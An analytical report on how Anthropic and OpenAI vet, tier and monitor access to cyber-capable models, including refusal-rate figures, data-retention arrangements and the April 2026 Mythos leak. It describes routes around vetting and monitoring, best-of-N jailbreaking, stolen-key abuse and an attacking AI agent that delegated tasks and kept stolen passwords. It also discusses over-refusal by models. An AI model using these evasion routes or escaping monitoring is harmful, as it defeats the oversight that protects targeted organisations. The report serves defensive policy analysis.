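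Banks calculate an indirect stake by multiplying the percentages owned at each step in the chain. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has a 30% stake, so the bank must identify them. If five people own 20% each, none of them reaches the threshold, and the bank has to identify only the person in control. A buyer who wants to stay hidden can therefore split a stake among relatives or nominees. The buyer can also lie about who the owners are, because the bank must verify that the named owners are real people but can generally take the customer's word that they own the stakes.

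The 25% test still applies, but on 13 February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the rules on when banks must apply it. Before then, banks repeated the check each time an existing customer opened another account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) lists the three occasions that remain: when the company first opens an account, when new facts cast doubt on what it said earlier, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for a check. The banking industry had wanted this change since the rule took effect, according to Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026).

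Anthropic's published list of what applicants should prepare does not include the names of owners. OpenAI's business check may cover them, as such checks often do, but the company doesn't publish the questions. This looks like a gap for the higher tiers, because a hostile intelligence service could buy a small security-testing firm and use its registration number, accreditations and record of discovered flaws to pass every other check in this section.

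Providers could copy the banks' current schedule by asking about ownership at the start and again when something changes. By contrast, Anthropic said in October that its earliest recipients, the members of Project Glasswing, would move into Specialized Access without reapproval for current models, though some had joined six months earlier.

### The users and their authority to test

Anthropic leaves much of the checking of individual users to their employers. An organisation applying for either of the higher tiers attests that it carries out background checks, and it may give access only to members of the team named in its application. An in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, also supplies its leader's name and its rough size. It must also provide either professional certificates in offensive security, published research or conference talks, or a redacted report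 of an internal test.

A certificate proves that its holder once passed an exam, and the holder may since have left the company. Background checks are more useful, but they examine only the identity a person presents. North Korean workers have obtained remote jobs at American technology companies under stolen identities, and a background check on the stolen name may find nothing wrong.

Even a trustworthy tester needs permission, because a penetration test without it is a crime. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit authority to test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both rules rely on promises about future tests, and permission can lapse during the work, for example when a client ends a contract or sells a server.

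A demonstration that OpenAI published in May shows how much depends on such promises. A user asked two models to run an exploit against a named live server. GPT-5.5 declined, even with the relaxed safeguards for verified defenders. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and used it to break into a test service. The request included no proof that the user owned the server, so the model's answer relied on the earlier vetting.

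Providers can get better evidence for some systems. Anthropic requires applicants who use its models through a cloud company to run a command in their cloud account, which shows that they administer it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites do something similar when they ask the owner to publish a random value on the site. A provider could demand this kind of proof for every target before a test begins. It would work well for public websites but poorly for a client's internal network, which the provider can't reach.

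### The stated use

Applicants describe their work and how they will use the model. Anyone can write a plausible description, so it proves little at first, but the provider can later compare it with what the account does. The approval letter in Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) limits the relaxed safeguards to the uses the applicant described and to one account ID. The company can narrow or revoke the approval if the activity falls outside those limits.

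Anthropic wants commercial testing firms to have a record kept by a third party. It accepts a recent CVE credit, a testing accreditation, a listing as an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

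Anthropic prefers links to public registries and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible because an applicant can't easily alter a registry run by someone else. A redacted report is easier to fake, since a reviewer can't call a client whose name is blacked out. An attacker can also earn a genuine CVE credit by reporting a minor flaw, so the credit doesn't show what that person does with serious ones.

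#### How export law separates recipients

The same ambiguity arises in US export law, because a defender and a spy may want to buy identical tools. In October 2021 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule controlling the equipment and software used to create, deliver or command "intrusion software". The rule took effect in March 2022. Intrusion software is designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

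An exporter of these tools would normally need a licence for most countries. License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, removes that need for many sales, depending on who receives the tool:

| Recipient or use | Treatment under ACE |
|---|---|
| Most private customers outside countries of concern | No licence needed |
| Anyone in an embargoed country | Exception unavailable |
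| Government bodies in countries of concern | Licence usually needed, with narrow exemptions |
| Private customers in the more restricted countries, including China and Russia | Licence usually needed, but banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of US firms can qualify |
| Any recipient that the exporter knows, or has reason to know, will attack systems without permission | Exception unavailable |

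The exporter considers where the recipient is, what kind of body it is, and whether there are signs of hostile use, but does not have to prove that the recipient's intentions are good. The rule also allows private recipients in restricted countries to take part in disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Security researchers campaigned for this after a 2015 draft that could have required them to seek licences before discussing flaws with colleagues abroad.

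Anthropic's reasons for refusing an applicant, published in October, are similar. The company considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the applicant's access or compel it to hand access over. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. However, Anthropic weighs these factors, whereas ACE sets conditions that an exporter can check in advance. Anthropic has since removed the list of reasons from its main programme page.

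Under this classification, a private company in a friendly country can pass and then quietly work for a government that would have failed. It still distinguishes between applicants more finely than the US government's June order on Mythos, which excluded people by nationality alone.

### The applicant's own security and promises

Someone who steals an honest recipient's password can do as much damage as a dishonest recipient. Anthropic currently asks applicants for Defense Access to attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. They must also replace their API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require sign-in methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Applicants for Red Team Access must already attest to controls on devices and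 outgoing network traffic, among other things.

An attestation is the applicant's own statement, but Anthropic can check part of it. Its developer console keeps access off until the settings for keys meet the tier's requirements. In-house red teams can also submit an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which come from independent security audits. Each covers only the systems the auditor examined, which may not include the laptops the testers will use.

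The best technical evidence in either programme comes from OpenAI's route for individuals. Applicants must register a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that can't be copied. During registration, the key sends signed information about its hardware model so OpenAI can tell it from an imitation. A forger would have to break the signature or steal the key. The check can't show who is holding the key. OpenAI removes access if the account later stops meeting the requirement.

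The last step is a contract, whose terms appear in English on the Telugu edition of OpenAI's application form. The applicant warrants that its answers are true and promises to report material changes. It may give access only to its own staff and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. If a breach of these terms harms a third party, the applicant must cover OpenAI's resulting costs without the usual limit on liability, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

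A bank should worry about breaking such a contract because it has money to lose, but a criminal with a shell company and a stolen passport can sign one with little to fear. Honest recipients may also forget to report a change, since the people who filled in the form have often left. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

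### Two procedures compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only, on a paid plan | Daybreak Blue only, on an eligible paid plan, aged 18 or over, with a hardware key |
| Companies | An owner or administrator applies once per organisation account | Application form, business check, then internal review |
| Target for a decision | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None published |
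| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service or product | Barred under Daybreak, with a separate partner programme |
| Access through other companies | Major clouds and participating platforms, with some limits | Amazon's Bedrock, with OpenAI's approval |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Try again if the system offers it |

Neither company explains clearly which decisions a person makes. OpenAI has used automated identity checks for individuals since February, and its company route includes an internal review of suitability. Anthropic's in-depth reviews for Specialized Access presumably involve people, but its two-day target for Defense Access would be hard to meet at scale without much automation. Anthropic's older programme, which had a single level of access, could be quick. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger van de Meer (2026) describes going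 through the process on the same September day that a safeguard interrupted a coding session.

Applicants who use a model through another company's platform are harder to check. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when customers reach its models through a third party. To address this, Anthropic makes those customers apply through its own portal, using a link from the platform, and it doesn't offer Specialized Access this way. On Amazon's Bedrock, it admits only organisations with an exemption from its data retention rules, because Bedrock cannot yet support human review of automated safety flags.

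#### Refusals and appeals

Anthropic is the more forgiving of the two. In July, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and offered an appeal form. The current rules recommend reapplying with stronger evidence. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while the company considers the rest of their application.

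An individual who fails OpenAI's checks may get another attempt. If the account remains ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants who cannot find out why they failed have little chance of fixing the problem.

In August, OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and invited the users to reapply. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had held access for over a month reapplied and received a notice that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible. Support would not restore the earlier result or change the new one. The fault may have let in people who should have failed, in which case rechecking them was reasonable, but the user had no way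 to learn whether they were one of those people.

Neither company publishes how many people apply, what share it refuses or how often it later finds that a decision was wrong. OpenAI says on its help pages that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions but does not name them, and Anthropic named no countries in its October list of factors. The companies also do not explain how they weigh foreign ownership or how often they recheck recipients.

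### The cost of mistakes

The real error rates are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants, or 1%, are malicious. The check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the 9,900 honest ones. Five malicious applicants get in, and the provider turns away 198 honest ones. About two thirds of its 293 refusals are therefore mistakes, even though the check is correct for about 98% of applicants.

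Honest applicants vastly outnumber malicious ones, so a vetting process that catches most malicious applicants and rarely refuses honest ones can still refuse more honest applicants than malicious ones. If only one applicant in a thousand were malicious, about 95% of refusals would be mistakes.

A stricter check might stop 99% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of honest ones.

| | Original check | Stricter check |
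|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants admitted | 5 | 1 |
| Honest applicants refused | 198 | 990 |
| Total refusals | 293 | 1,089 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 68% | 91% |

The stricter check keeps out four more malicious applicants, but it also keeps out 792 more honest ones, or 198 for each malicious one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could do with the access. It may well be worthwhile for Specialized Access, where the work includes testing power grids and flight systems. It probably isn't for Defense Access, particularly now that a refused attacker can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

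Letting people reapply can greatly increase the chance of admission for both malicious and honest applicants. If every attempt were independent, a malicious applicant with a 5% chance each time would have a 40% chance of getting in within ten attempts. Under Anthropic's seven-day rule, ten attempts could take as little as nine weeks, plus the time for reviews. A second attempt would clear all but about four of the 198 honest applicants rejected the first time.

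Real attempts to pass the checks aren't independent, because a provider can recognise a person or company that has applied before, and an honest applicant from an excluded region will fail every time. The provider needs to link repeated applications, including those under slightly different names. Otherwise, letting someone with a blurred passport photo try again also gives a patient attacker more chances to pass.

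### Objections to vetting

Many users dislike handing a passport and a selfie to Persona. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* notes that Persona had recently met similar hostility when it tried and failed to bring its technology to Discord. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports worries about how the companies store the data and what else they might use it for. Security researchers have another reason to worry, because a database linking researchers' faces to their work would interest the people they investigate.

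Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images, that contracts limit how Persona may use them, and that Anthropic does not train its models on the images or the other identity data. Anthropic can still view the records when it needs to, for example during an appeal. These assurances address misuse by the companies better than they address theft. A provider could reduce the risk of theft by deleting the images soon after a decision, though it would then find it harder to recognise a rejected applicant who reapplied under another name.

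Many of the people who find serious flaws work alone, yet independent researchers face stricter requirements than companies do. They need a paid plan and, at OpenAI, a hardware key, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets them apply as individuals for the tier that covers offensive testing. Setting up a one-person consultancy to get round this does not work at Anthropic unless the consultancy has a CVE credit or similar proof in its own name, because small firms without such proof need two certified testers.

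The providers can argue that a lone researcher has no employer to run background checks, control devices or notice odd behaviour. That justifies extra caution about the most permissive access, but it is a weaker reason to exclude individuals with long public records of responsible disclosure. A provider can learn more from such a record than from a year-old business registration. OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals may have Daybreak Red as an exception, but it offers no way to apply for that exception.

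The third complaint is about the power that vetting gives AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that these companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and that access has become a source of competitive advantage in the security industry. A security firm that fails the check may lose business to a rival that passed. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion, and both sell their own security products.

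Someone has to decide who gets access, and the provider is a reasonable choice because it can see how people misuse its model. It also has good reason to keep some checks secret, since attackers would tailor their applications to pass them. But it could publish the number of refusals and let an independent reviewer re-examine disputed cases without helping attackers.

Such a review would also let in some malicious applicants. In the example above, suppose all 293 refused applicants appealed, and the reviewer admitted 80% of the honest ones and 5% of the malicious ones. About 158 honest applicants would gain access, and the number of malicious recipients would double from five to ten. That seems acceptable for Defense Access, because honest applicants would gain a useful tool while attackers would gain little that isn't already available. For Specialized Access, a reviewer should probably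 require new evidence before overturning a refusal.

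## Setting access tiers and monitoring use

After admitting a recipient, a provider has to make its model more useful to that recipient than to everyone else. It also has to detect any misuse by the recipient, which requires records that many recipients do not want a supplier to keep.

### How one model can behave differently for different recipients

Classifiers run outside the model, so a provider can loosen them for one account without affecting others. Trained refusals are part of the weights, which are the same for every user, so a provider that wants fewer refusals usually has to train another version of the model.

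Anthropic sets access tiers mainly by adjusting classifiers, which is how it made both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from one model. Opus 5 had looser classifiers than Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but its classifiers blocked scans of compiled programs, penetration tests and exploit writing. Members of the Cyber Verification Program could get a version with fewer of these restrictions.

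OpenAI also loosens classifiers for approved users, but its own test suggests that this makes little difference to the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered requests for such things as chains of exploits and ways round a login:

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
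| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers, but this raised the share by only half a percentage point. The model's own training caused nearly all the refusals, so OpenAI had to train a separate model to remove them.

Looser classifiers matter more for ordinary defensive work. In a demonstration OpenAI published in May, a user asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. With the looser safeguards for verified defenders, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

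#### GPT-5.4-Cyber and its successors

According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, OpenAI's line of permissive models began in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could also look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, but security researchers complained that it still refused too often. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

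OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released that month, to refuse less and also to find unknown flaws and chain exploits together. The extra training left it worse than the general model it came from on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. A team that mainly sends reports to maintainers might be better off with the general model.

The newest version, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rates its cyber abilities as Critical, the highest level on its own risk scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set. The line began with more permissive versions of public models and now includes specialised,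 much more dangerous ones, so the choice of recipients matters more than it did in April.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Each of the tiers that Anthropic introduced in October includes Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards and Opus and Sonnet models from version 5.5 onwards. The tiers differ in what the classifiers permit.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
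| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Meant for | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams testing systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
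| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Many customers need none of these access tiers, because anyone can use the public models to review code, look for flaws in their own source code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most infrastructure operators. It reserves Specialized Access for teams whose work Red Team Access still blocks, so an electricity company doesn't qualify just by running a grid.

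Every tier forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, but competent criminals will rarely state theirs. In September, before the tiers existed, Anthropic (2026) told a newly approved member that the safeguards would still block ransomware development regardless of the member's status. The tiers change only the cyber safeguards, so those for other subjects, such as biology, still apply in full.

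#### From the organisation to the workspace

Anthropic issues its approval, which it calls a grant, to an organisation. On its developer platform, the grant has no effect until an administrator attaches it to a workspace, a compartment of the account with its own users and settings. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the administrator creates a workspace, adds the approved people and switches the grant on. The workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's security requirements, which for the two higher tiers include turning off API keys. Customers on the Enterprise plan attach the grant to a role instead, and on the smaller Team plan it covers every user.

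This arrangement lets a company hold several tiers at once. Its penetration testers can work in one workspace with Red Team Access and its analysts in another with Defense Access, while most employees have no grant. Anthropic recommends treating each grant like any other privileged access.

If an organisation exceeds the user limit for its tier, every workspace with that grant loses access until the number comes down. Every administrator counts towards the limit, whether or not they do any testing, so a company with 26 administrators would exceed the limit for Specialized Access even with no testers. This gives large companies a reason to reduce the number of administrators, which is also good security practice. However, carelessly appointing another administrator could interrupt a test that is already under way.

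### OpenAI's tiers and the cloud companies

Unlike Anthropic's tiers, OpenAI's two tiers use different models. The Blue tier gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the cyber classifiers, to find flaws, review code, analyse malware and check patches. The Red tier gives them the Cyber models for advanced research, exploit validation and security testing.

OpenAI now has something close to a third tier. Organisations that already have Daybreak Red need additional approval to use GPT-6-Cyber (TrustList, *GPT-6-Cyber*, 2026). Shao (*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026) reported that only a small number of customers would get the model at first. OpenAI plans to extend it to everyone with Red. If it does, its strongest model and widest permissions will again be in the same tier, whereas all three of Anthropic's tiers include its strongest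 models.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It limited the released version to defensive use and said it would open the model's more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

Customers who use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud can use any of Anthropic's three access tiers. They turn the tier on for their linked cloud account, and access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval. On Google's Agent Platform, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announces that both Blue and Red are available through Amazon's Bedrock. A recipient can have access grants from two providers in one Amazon account, each with its own rules about what counts as defence.

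### What CyScenarioBench shows

Anthropic tested the effect of its tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cyber tasks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 at most |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
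| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

The classifiers clearly distinguish between tiers. Someone with a Defense account would get very little of this work done, while someone with a Red Team account would lose no capability, since the model completed as many tasks at that tier as it did with no safeguards. The 16 tasks it failed under Red Team Access were either too hard for it or ones the model itself refused.

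Opus 5.5 evidently has few trained refusals that would stop this kind of work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still refused 98% of advanced requests with its classifiers off. The companies used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Anthropic depends more on its classifiers. An attacker who bypassed them could use the model for most of this work, but one who bypassed Sol's classifiers would still have to overcome the model's training.

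With only 50 tasks, the percentages are approximate. Blocking 46 of them (92%) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 97%, and a tier that blocked 5% of legitimate red-team work could easily show no blocks in a sample this small. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks. The 92% figure is a good result only if the blocked tasks were outside the tier. Defense Access covers validating flaws, so blocking a task of that kind would be a failure.

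The benchmark also can't show whether the right people hold each tier, because the safeguards respond to the access granted to an account, regardless of who is using it. If Anthropic gave Red Team Access to a criminal gang, the result would be the same, with no tasks blocked and 34 completed. Anthropic said the evaluations gave it confidence that it could safely extend advanced capabilities to more defenders. The evaluations support that claim for Defense Access, where a dishonest recipient gains little. For Red Team Access, safety depends almost entirely on the vetting and on what the provider can see afterwards.

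### The conflict over records

Banks and other firms with confidential data often negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each had a 1% chance, at least one of 300 would work about 95% of the time. A provider that discards each attempt cannot detect the repetition.

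Attackers also divide their work among sessions and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Attackers sometimes take over an honest customer's account, and a provider may be able to recognise this only by comparing the attacker's requests with the customer's usual ones.

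Recipients have an equally strong case against letting the provider keep their conversations. A bank that uses the model to search its payment system for flaws sends it source code and gets back a list of weaknesses, perhaps with working exploits. That list is at or near its most dangerous for the next few weeks, while the bank tests a patch. If the provider keeps the conversation, someone who breaks into the provider's systems could steal the bank's list and those of its competitors. A software company also has to worry that its supplier may be a rival, as Anthropic is to Google and Microsoft.

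Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that many regulated firms must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If another company starts storing their data, they may have to notify all their customers and change their contracts.

#### The 30-day rule and its exceptions

In June, Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for Mythos-class models, including Fable, on every platform, overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allows employees to open a conversation only if automated systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers does this with tools that prevent copying, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data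 after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer.

Customers could keep zero retention for other models by using a separate workspace, but this didn't help a bank that wanted the best model for its most sensitive code. On 1 September, Anthropic relented and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it had a replacement ready.

The exception extends to the Cyber Verification Program. Its rules require retention, but Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos use the programme's models with zero retention for internal work. An exempt organisation with Red Team Access can therefore develop exploits while Anthropic keeps no record of it. By contrast, Anthropic or its cloud provider keeps ordinary business customers' Fable data for 30 days, even for routine work such as drafting memos. The exempt firms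 are presumably large and well supervised, but Anthropic would struggle to notice a malicious employee inside one of them. The exception is narrower for firms that sell security products built on the model, which must keep retention on.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets Anthropic monitor records that the customer keeps. The customer's prompts and the model's replies are stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.

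When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team retrieves the case and can feed it into the software it already uses for other alarms. The case contains no prompts or replies, so investigators have to look in the customer's own records to find out what happened. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes a statement from Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

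| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | With Anthropic or, on some clouds, in the cloud environment | Approved Anthropic reviewers, after a serious flag or the customer's written request |
| Zero data retention | Not kept | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | Staff the customer authorises, at any time, and automated monitoring systems |

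Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the content under the new system, and Anthropic does not use the content to train models or classifiers. For Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

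Having the customer do the review suits security work because an authorised penetration test looks much like a real attack from outside, and the bank knows which tests it approved. Its staff can dismiss a false alarm in minutes without showing outsiders the code. The system should work well against thieves who steal the bank's credentials and against AI agents that go further than their users intended, because the bank wants to know about both.

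It works much worse if the customer is the one misusing the model. A front company that passed the vetting would receive the warnings about its own attacks, and a dishonest tester might be on the team that reads them. Since the customer controls the storage, it could presumably also delete evidence that Anthropic would have kept under the old rule. Anthropic's announcement specifies no deadline for answering a flag and no consequence for ignoring one. For Red Team and Specialized Access, a better compromise might be for Anthropic to receive only the flags, which contain no customer data, and to ask for an explanation when a customer accumulates many of them.

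Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security cautions that these were large buyers that chose to take part. They have security teams that can review the flags, but a small software company may have nobody to do so.

The rollout began recently. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November, and Pogorelec described it two days later as a public beta. Eligible organisations can use it on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and support on Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. The Cyber Verification Program's rules still treat the system as a future option, so Bedrock customers need a retention exemption to join the program.

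OpenAI says it monitors Daybreak accounts too. Its coding agent, Codex, also has an auto-review mode that checks actions needing special permission before the agent carries them out, and can block those that risk serious destruction. This could stop an agent from wiping a server, whereas logs would only show the damage afterwards. In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use the mode but did not require it.

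### A bank with three jobs

Suppose a bank has rewritten the program that approves its card payments. It wants to review the code, check whether a suspected flaw is real, and then have its red team attack the system before launch.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Review the bank's own code | No grant needed | Ordinary model, or Daybreak Blue if safeguards interfere |
| Validate a suspected flaw | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue for simpler checks, Daybreak Red for exploit validation |
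| Authorised penetration test | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |

The bank's developers can do the code review with a public model. If the review turns up a possible memory error, the security team needs to know whether an attacker could use it. Defense Access covers validation, but the surest way to validate a memory error is often to write an exploit, which requires Red Team Access. A team with Defense Access might show that a malformed payment crashes the program, then find that the classifiers block exploit development. It could hand the flaw to colleagues with Red Team Access or fix it without proving that an attacker could use it.

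The penetration test needs Red Team Access from the start, along with permission from whoever is responsible for the system. OpenAI likewise lists penetration testing under Daybreak Red. If the bank has eight administrators and fourteen testers, they take up 22 of Anthropic's 75 places. If it hires an outside firm instead, that firm must submit its own application and get separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic forbids using Claude for denial-of-service testing in every tier, so the bank will need other tools to test whether the payment system survives such an attack.

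The bank doesn't need Specialized Access to test its own card system, but the operator of the network that banks use to send each other money might need it if Red Team Access still blocked the operator's authorised tests.

If the bank uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the penetration test will probably trigger several Safety Cases, because the model will be doing what the monitoring is designed to detect. Someone outside the red team should compare each case with the approved targets and dates. Otherwise, a tester who strayed onto another company's server could clear the resulting case.

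## Preventing leaks and withdrawing access

Vetting and access tiers both depend on an account being used only by the people the provider approved, for the work they described. This condition can fail in four ways, and vetting does much to prevent only the first.

| Failure | What vetting can do | Technical controls that help |
|---|---|---|
| An approved recipient misuses its access | Exclude firms with hidden owners, false records or legal duties to a hostile state | Access tiers, records of use |
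| An insider passes access or findings to outsiders | Little beyond the employer's background checks | Fewer users, alerts for unusual activity |
| A thief steals an honest recipient's credentials | Confirm that the recipient has basic protections | Hardware keys, short-lived API keys |
| A supplier's environment lets outsiders in | Nothing, unless the provider vets suppliers too | Supplier accounts that reach only the models they need |

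Even against the first failure, a good record proves less than it seems to, because a criminal may also have earned payments that would look good on an application. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into.

Insiders are harder still to screen out, because people who attack systems often have the work history that security employers look for. One member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic banned had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another. OpenAI says it is tightening need-to-know access among its own staff and improving its detection of unusual behaviour by them. A recipient with dozens of approved testers needs to do the same.

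Thieves steal AI credentials to resell them, to make someone else pay for the computing, and to make attacks appear to come from the customer. Anthropic found criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political hacker who ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. Anthropic's rule that programme members replace their keys at least every seven days would have interrupted both. The rule would do less against malware, used by other criminals, that stays on the victim's computer and collects each new login. Requiring a physical device to sign in is a better defence against that malware.

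Criminals have also begun targeting restricted models through suppliers. One Russian-speaking group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar techniques. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it. According to Anthropic, all of them failed.

### The April 2026 case

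A less determined group had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, a few members of a private chat channel for people who hunt for unreleased AI models began using it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which follows reporting by Bloomberg, reports that they got in through a contractor's environment, apparently with help from someone the contractor employed. They had worked out where to find the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they drew partly on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company, so a leak at one supplier helped outsiders get in through another.

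After seeing screenshots and a live demonstration from the group, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group had used the model regularly for those two weeks, still had access, and had not used it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from journalists, though it did not say so. Later that month, VKTR noted that Anthropic had still not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

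Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its inquiry. Its September account of misuse, which covers activity up to August, mentions one case of illicit distillation (training another model on the outputs of a Fable or Mythos-class model) but no malicious cyber operation using a Mythos-class model. The absence of a reported operation is consistent with the group's claim to have been merely curious, but Anthropic could only report the misuse it had found.

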